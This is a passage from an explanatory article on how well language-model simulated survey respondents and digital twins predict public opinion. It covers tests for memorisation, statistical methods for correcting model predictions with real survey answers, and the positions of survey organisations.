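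Accuracy varied by subject. The models averaged 67% when predicting which party respondents thought would best improve welfare, but 23% when predicting where respondents stood between independence for Taiwan and unification with China. The random forest got 56% on the Taiwan question. That question has 11 possible answers, which makes an exact match harder, and the researchers suspect that safety training may also have made the models evasive.

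### Digital twins

Digital twins usually have much more information about each person. The best-known study, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford in 2024, built twins of about 1,000 people from long interviews. IBM's *Meet your AI twin* describes the twins as matching people's answers to the General Social Survey with 85% accuracy. The figure is actually a ratio:

normalised accuracy = share of a person's answers that the twin matches / share that the person repeats two weeks later

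If people repeat 80% of their answers and their twins match 68%, the normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. This division is reasonable because a twin can't be expected to predict a person's answers better than that person's own earlier answers do. But Fable's accuracy looked most like memory on the General Social Survey.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, note that earlier tests of twins used known surveys and experiments that the model may have read about. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to about 500 questions and ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, mixing replications with new and unpublished work. For each outcome they calculated

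accuracy = 1 − average difference between person and twin / range of the scale

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, which means they were off by about one point on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation between people and their twins averaged only 0.197. The table adds figures from InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026) for simpler versions. The third column is the accuracy divided by 0.817, the accuracy with which people from the same panel reproduced their own answers to an earlier set of tasks.

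| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Accuracy relative to people's own consistency | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 answers | 0.748 | 92% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 91% | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 90% | – |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 77% | – |

These twins would therefore score 92% on a ratio like Park's, but a model given no information about the person would score 90%. A twin's high ratio is hard to interpret without a generic persona's score on the same questions for comparison.

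Twins can have high accuracy and a low correlation because accuracy measures how close their answers are to people's ratings, while correlation measures whether the twins of people who give higher ratings also give higher ratings. Suppose three people rate three statements from 0 to 10. Their ratings are (9, 5, 1), (10, 4, 2) and (8, 6, 0), and all three twins answer (9, 5, 1). The average error is two thirds of a point, so the accuracy is 93%. But the twins all give the same rating to any one statement, so their answers can't show which person agrees with it most. Peng and colleagues count the correlation as zero in such cases.

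The correlation also depends on the direction of the comparison. Park's team calculated correlations across the questions answered by one person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across the people answering one question. In the example, the first method gives correlations of 1, 0.96 and 0.96, because everyone agrees with the first statement and rejects the last, and the twins' answers follow the same pattern. A twin can score well by this method just by giving common answers.

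A correlation of 0.197 means that the twins account for only about 4% of the differences between people, but a much higher correlation may not be possible with this information. Peng and colleagues also trained a statistical model on other participants' real answers to each question. The model needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins, and even with 650 its correlation stayed below 0.29.

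They were less useful for measuring the public as a whole. Their average answer to a question was off by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error of a poll of eight to ten people, and the 500 answers didn't reduce this error. The correlations were especially low on political questions, in line with Smith's finding that Pew's twins estimated the public mood poorly.

The twins usually behaved more rationally than people. According to InternetUA, they reproduced human irrationality only when they cited classic studies from their training data, which suggests that memory affected some results. A test that only repeated famous experiments could therefore make the twins appear to share human biases when they were just reproducing published findings.

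*Science Advances* published the study in September 2026. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* lists the twins' main faults, including answering as an average member of a group and being too optimistic about technology. In the same month, Gupta (2026) reported in the *Science News* article *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are based on. The article appears to cover the same study, so it isn't separate evidence.

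Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes HugAgent, a smaller study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere that directly tested whether twins can infer more than people have told them. It used interviews with 54 people about health care, surveillance and housing. The best results were 77.6% for inferring a person's current beliefs and 68.6% for predicting their answers in new hypothetical situations. People matched their own answers 85.7% of the time when asked again two weeks later.

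The interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%. Longer interviews didn't reliably improve accuracy further, and one model's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as the interview went on. On health care, GPT-4o could tell whether somebody would change their mind only 49% of the time, but when it correctly expected a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. People may say a lot about their views in an interview without revealing what would change those views.

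### Which tests exclude memory

Testing a model on published questions in their original wording does not rule out memory. Rewording the questions helps a little, because a model that has memorised only the exact wording may not recognise the new version. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on reworded exam questions. Most became less accurate as the wording moved further from the original, with an average drop of 20 percentage points in both law and ethics. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy hardly fell, but when the researchers hid parts of the questions, it partly reproduced the missing text in 76.6% of cases, more than any other model. A model can therefore pass a rewording test even on questions it has seen.

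Rewording questions to rule out memorisation works even less well for surveys than for exams. The correct answer to an exam question stays the same when the question is reworded, but people may answer a reworded survey question differently, so the published percentages are no longer a reliable check on the model's predictions. A model that has read that 68% of the public supports legal cannabis can also use that figure however the question is phrased.

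Unpublished surveys, such as those in the new studies by Peng and colleagues, are a considerably better test because the model can't have read their results. But if the survey took place before the model's cutoff, the training text may still contain other polls on the same subject, and articles about how people reacted to the same events. A good score then rules out memorisation of the answer but not interpolation between similar polls. The researchers also have to keep the results private, because a survey is useless for this purpose once a later model has trained on it.

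Testing a model on events after its training gives the best protection against memorisation, as long as the model has no web search and the researchers record its answers before the results exist. Verasight's Senate forecasts and the polls from autumn 2026 meet this standard, apart from some uncertainty about the models' exact cutoffs. A model can still carry old results forward in these tests, so the latest published result is a better baseline than random answers. If pollsters have never asked a question, the model has no earlier result to repeat.

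Verasight has already prepared another test of this kind by generating answers, along with the Senate forecasts, to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, whose results had not come out when Verasight published its report. Questions repeated from earlier years will mostly test whether GPT-6 Sol can update an old poll, so any new ones will be a better test of whether it can predict opinion without one.

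## When can generated answers be used as evidence about a population?

Even a model that does well on polls it can't have read will be wrong by some amount on the next question, and its answers don't show by how much. Generating more of them doesn't help, because an average of N generated answers has

expected squared error = bias² + variance / N

The bias is the gap between the average the model would give with unlimited answers and the true average among people. Generating more answers reduces only the sampling error. Lower sampling error explains most of the advantage that 1,000 generated Yelp reviews had over 8 real ones.

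Suppose that 50% of the public supports a policy, but a model's personas support it 57% of the time. With 100 generated answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 67%, which includes the true figure. With 100,000, it would run from 56.7% to 57.3%, which excludes it. The interval formula assumes that the answers come from randomly chosen members of the public. Generated answers come from the model, so the interval measures only how precisely we know what the model would say. Generating more answers narrows the interval but doesn't correct the model's bias, which is why the error barely changed when Morris and colleagues simulated ten times as many people for Verasight.

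*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) proposes limiting the number of generated answers so that the confidence interval stays wide enough to cover the human figure. In the example, an interval centred on 57% no longer includes 50% once there are about 190 answers. But choosing the right limit requires human data, because the limit depends on how wrong the model tends to be.

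### Correcting the model with real answers

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use human data to correct the predictions directly. A researcher needs a random sample of people who answered the question, a much larger file that describes people from the same population but lacks their answers (such as a census extract), and a model that predicts an answer from a person's traits. The estimate is

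θ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ ( Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ) )

The first term is the model's average prediction for the N people in the file, whose traits are X̃ⱼ. The second is its average error on the n people in the sample, whose traits are Xᵢ and whose real answers are Yᵢ.

Suppose the model predicts 57% support in the file and 58% among 500 real respondents, of whom 50% actually support the policy. The predictions for the respondents are 8 points too high on average, so the estimate is 57 − 8 = 49%. This is one point below the plain survey result because, judging by the predictions, the sample happened to contain slightly too many people of the kinds that support the policy.

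The method stays valid even when the model is poor. The average prediction has the same expected value in the file and in the sample, so the two cancel in expectation and leave the true average. If the model predicted support from everyone, the first term would be 100%, the correction would be −50 points, and the estimate would be the survey's own 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

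It also does not matter whether the model memorised, interpolated or extrapolated. A model that has read last year's poll on the same question may make better predictions. However, the model must not have learned from the sample used for the correction, because its errors on that sample would be unusually small, making the correction too small. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, note that this requirement is weaker than keeping all related material out of the training text.

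The variance of the estimate is

variance = Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

For the survey alone, the variance is Var(Y) / n. With a very large file the first term nearly disappears, so the predictions help if the model's errors vary less than people's answers do. A model that is 20 points too high for everybody is as useful as one with no bias, because a constant error adds no variance.

A bad model can still waste real answers. If its predictions are unrelated to people's answers but vary just as much, Var(Y − f) is twice Var(Y), and 500 respondents are worth only 250. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

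θ̂ = average real answer + λ × (average prediction in the file − average prediction in the sample)

A weight of 0 gives the ordinary survey result and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The researcher picks the weight that minimises the estimated variance, so a useless model gets a weight near 0. The paper found that the result was essentially never worse than using the survey alone.

### What the correction can save

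With unlimited predictions, the best weight is Cov(Y, f) / Var(f), and the variance falls to (1 − r²) × Var(Y) / n. Here r is the correlation, across people, between predicted and real answers. So n respondents are worth

n / (1 − r²)

| Correlation between predicted and real answers | What 500 respondents are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 |
| 0.35 | 570 |
| 0.5 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 980 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 |

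The gain is small until the correlation is fairly high, and the digital twins built from 500 answers reached only about 0.20.

With a limited number of predictions, the formula multiplies r² by N / (N + n), where N is the number of predictions and n is the number of respondents. At a correlation of 0.7, 500 respondents are equivalent to 662 with 500 predictions, 902 with 5,000 and 976 with 100,000. More generated answers help here, but they can't raise the equivalent number of respondents above 980.

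A model that gives the same percentage for everyone has a correlation of zero and adds nothing, even if the percentage is exactly right. The correction uses only a model's ability to predict how people's answers differ, and simulated respondents tend to be weak at this.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* takes the opposite approach, using the model's estimate for the whole population and counting it as w extra respondents:

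estimate = (n × survey share + w × model's share) / (n + w)

Combining n real respondents with a model worth w respondents on similar questions gives a result worth n + w respondents on average. The researchers set the weights for their models on six survey programmes and tested them on a seventh, where adding the models' answers made 5 real respondents worth 29, 20 worth 43 and 100 worth 123. Adding more models hardly helped, because they make the same mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen together were worth 25 respondents, and the best one alone was worth 23.

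Pooling adds the equivalent of a fixed number of respondents, while the correction adds a percentage of the sample. A model equivalent to 23 respondents adds 23% to a survey of 100 but only about 2% to a survey of 1,000. A correction that gains 3% adds the equivalent of 3 respondents to the first survey and 30 to the second. Pooling also leaves some of the bias in the estimate. In the earlier example, combining 100 real respondents with a model weighted as 23 would move the expected estimate from 50% to 51.3%, and the researcher would have no sign of the shift.

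### Measured savings

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, argue that predictions should be treated as potentially informative observations, with human subjects as the standard. Hullman and colleagues report that the study combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and that the combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of about 0.35.

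Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested four ways of generating answers on three questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the average error was between 35% and 86% of the true value. Correcting the estimates with 100 real answers and a tuned weight on the generated answers reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. Nearly all of this improvement came from the real answers. Adding the generated answers increased the effective sample by only 1% to 7%, averaged over the questions, and the largest single gain was 14%, on diet. When the weight was fixed at 1, adding them reduced the effective sample by 32% to 43% on average.

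The same study also compared ways to use a fixed number of real answers. Researchers often use them all to fine-tune the model, but keeping most of them for the correction gave much better estimates.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 83 questions. It combined the General Social Survey and a national health survey with census data on more than three million people. For estimates of averages, the best language models increased the effective sample size by 2.6% in the health survey and 2.8% in the General Social Survey. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys increased it by 12.2% and 7.5%. For the General Social Survey, which had 3,544 respondents, these gains are equivalent to about 100 extra interviews with a language model and 270 with a statistical model.

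The gains were larger for facts tied to age and income than for attitudes. The statistical models produced gains of about 35% for self-rated health and physical limitations, but little gain for many social and political attitudes. Gains were also usually smaller for relationships between traits and answers than for averages.

A language model has an advantage on new questions, since a statistical model needs past answers to learn from. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers, about as good as a statistical model trained on 1,000 of those answers. But self-rated health is an old question that people have written a lot about, so this result may overstate how well a language model would do on a new one.

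Better models should raise these figures, though Hullman and colleagues note a limit, because people's own answers are inconsistent. They also ask whether a researcher who has collected enough real answers to measure the bias reliably still needs the model. A researcher who would gain 3% from using the model often won't need it.

### What the correction needs

The real sample must be random, or have weights that make up for how it was drawn. Suppose that true support for a policy is 50%, but supporters are more likely to respond, so that 55% of respondents support it at every combination of traits in the file. The corrected estimate will settle on 55%, with a narrower interval than before. Wei and Zhu warn that the method doesn't repair bias from people who refuse to take part or whom the survey can't reach. NORC, the organisation at the University of Chicago that conducts the General Social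 Survey, argues that anyone who cares about credibility has "only one choice", probability sampling. NORC sells access to a probability panel, but the mathematics supports its argument here. Such samples are hard to get in practice. Morris and colleagues put the share of Americans who complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts at roughly 0.5% to 2%.

An estimate for a subgroup needs answers from real members of that subgroup, because a correction calculated for the whole population misses errors that cancel out between subgroups. Morris and colleagues found such errors in Verasight's simulation, which was off by 6.6 points overall but by 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because it pulled both groups towards an even split. Correcting each group separately works, but the correction for a group with only 25 members in the sample is based on just those people.

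Giving the model a question's real overall result, which helped with party groups, partly addresses this problem. With that result, the best model in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* estimated the answers of 20 American groups as accurately as interviews with 163 members of each group would have. Adding answers from 25 real members raised that number to 186. These are averages over questions from one pollster around one election, so they don't guarantee that the estimate for any particular group is right.

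If nobody has answered a question, researchers can't measure the model's error on it or correct for that error, and for the public of 1850 they can never collect the missing answers. Hullman and colleagues show that it is unsafe to assume the model will be as accurate as it was on similar questions, even when that accuracy is high. In a simulation they cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet using its labels in place of human ones gave a biased result, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The errors were related to the traits under study, so they didn't average out.

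When a survey can't ask everyone everything, it is better to ask a few people each question than to leave some questions to the model. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, asking 50 people every question and pooling their answers with the best model's was worth 81 respondents per question. Asking 100 people half the questions and showing the model their answers when it estimated the rest was worth 72.

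### What survey organisations and researchers accept

The *Code of Ethics* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the profession's main American body, says that generated responses are not research participants, that studies must identify them as the work of AI, and that words such as "poll" and "survey" imply human respondents. A corrected estimate arguably meets this standard, since the real answers determine its expected value, but 100,000 persona replies do not. AAPOR hasn't rejected AI altogether, and its task force report, *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), sets out principles for evaluation, human oversight and disclosure.

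Individual organisations go further. Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion, its vice president Courtney Kennedy says in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), although Pew has tested digital twins. Verian, a survey company, says that synthetic samples can't replace the richness and legitimacy of real responses in social research. NORC published an article titled *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*, but its staff also helped with research on combining synthetic respondents with probability panels and presented it at JSM 2026, a statistics conference. NORC therefore seems closer to the academics who favour correction than its title suggests, since both want to base estimates on a random sample of people.

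More accurate generated answers would still face an objection about what Verian calls "legitimacy". In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, the political communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries that leaders will learn the public's views from AI and repeat them back to the public, so that something artificial shapes what people take to be real opinion.

Researchers who defend limited uses of generated answers mostly mean uses in the early stages of a study. In the same article, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab accepts simulated focus groups for a political party's internal brainstorming but not for deciding whether to join an alliance. An article from Stanford (2025) lists pilot studies and estimating the best sample size as possible uses. Mistakes at this stage matter less because a study with human participants follows.

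Simulations can still mislead researchers who use them to plan studies. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A team that chose its next experiment this way would pursue many false leads. Using simulations to choose a sample size is even riskier, because models tend to exaggerate effects and the necessary sample is proportional to 1 / effect². If a model makes an effect look 50% larger than it is, the recommended sample will be less than half the size the study needs. Simulated answers also vary too little, which lowers the recommended size further. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report how they used simulations in planning alongside the human results, which would show how often the simulations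 were right.
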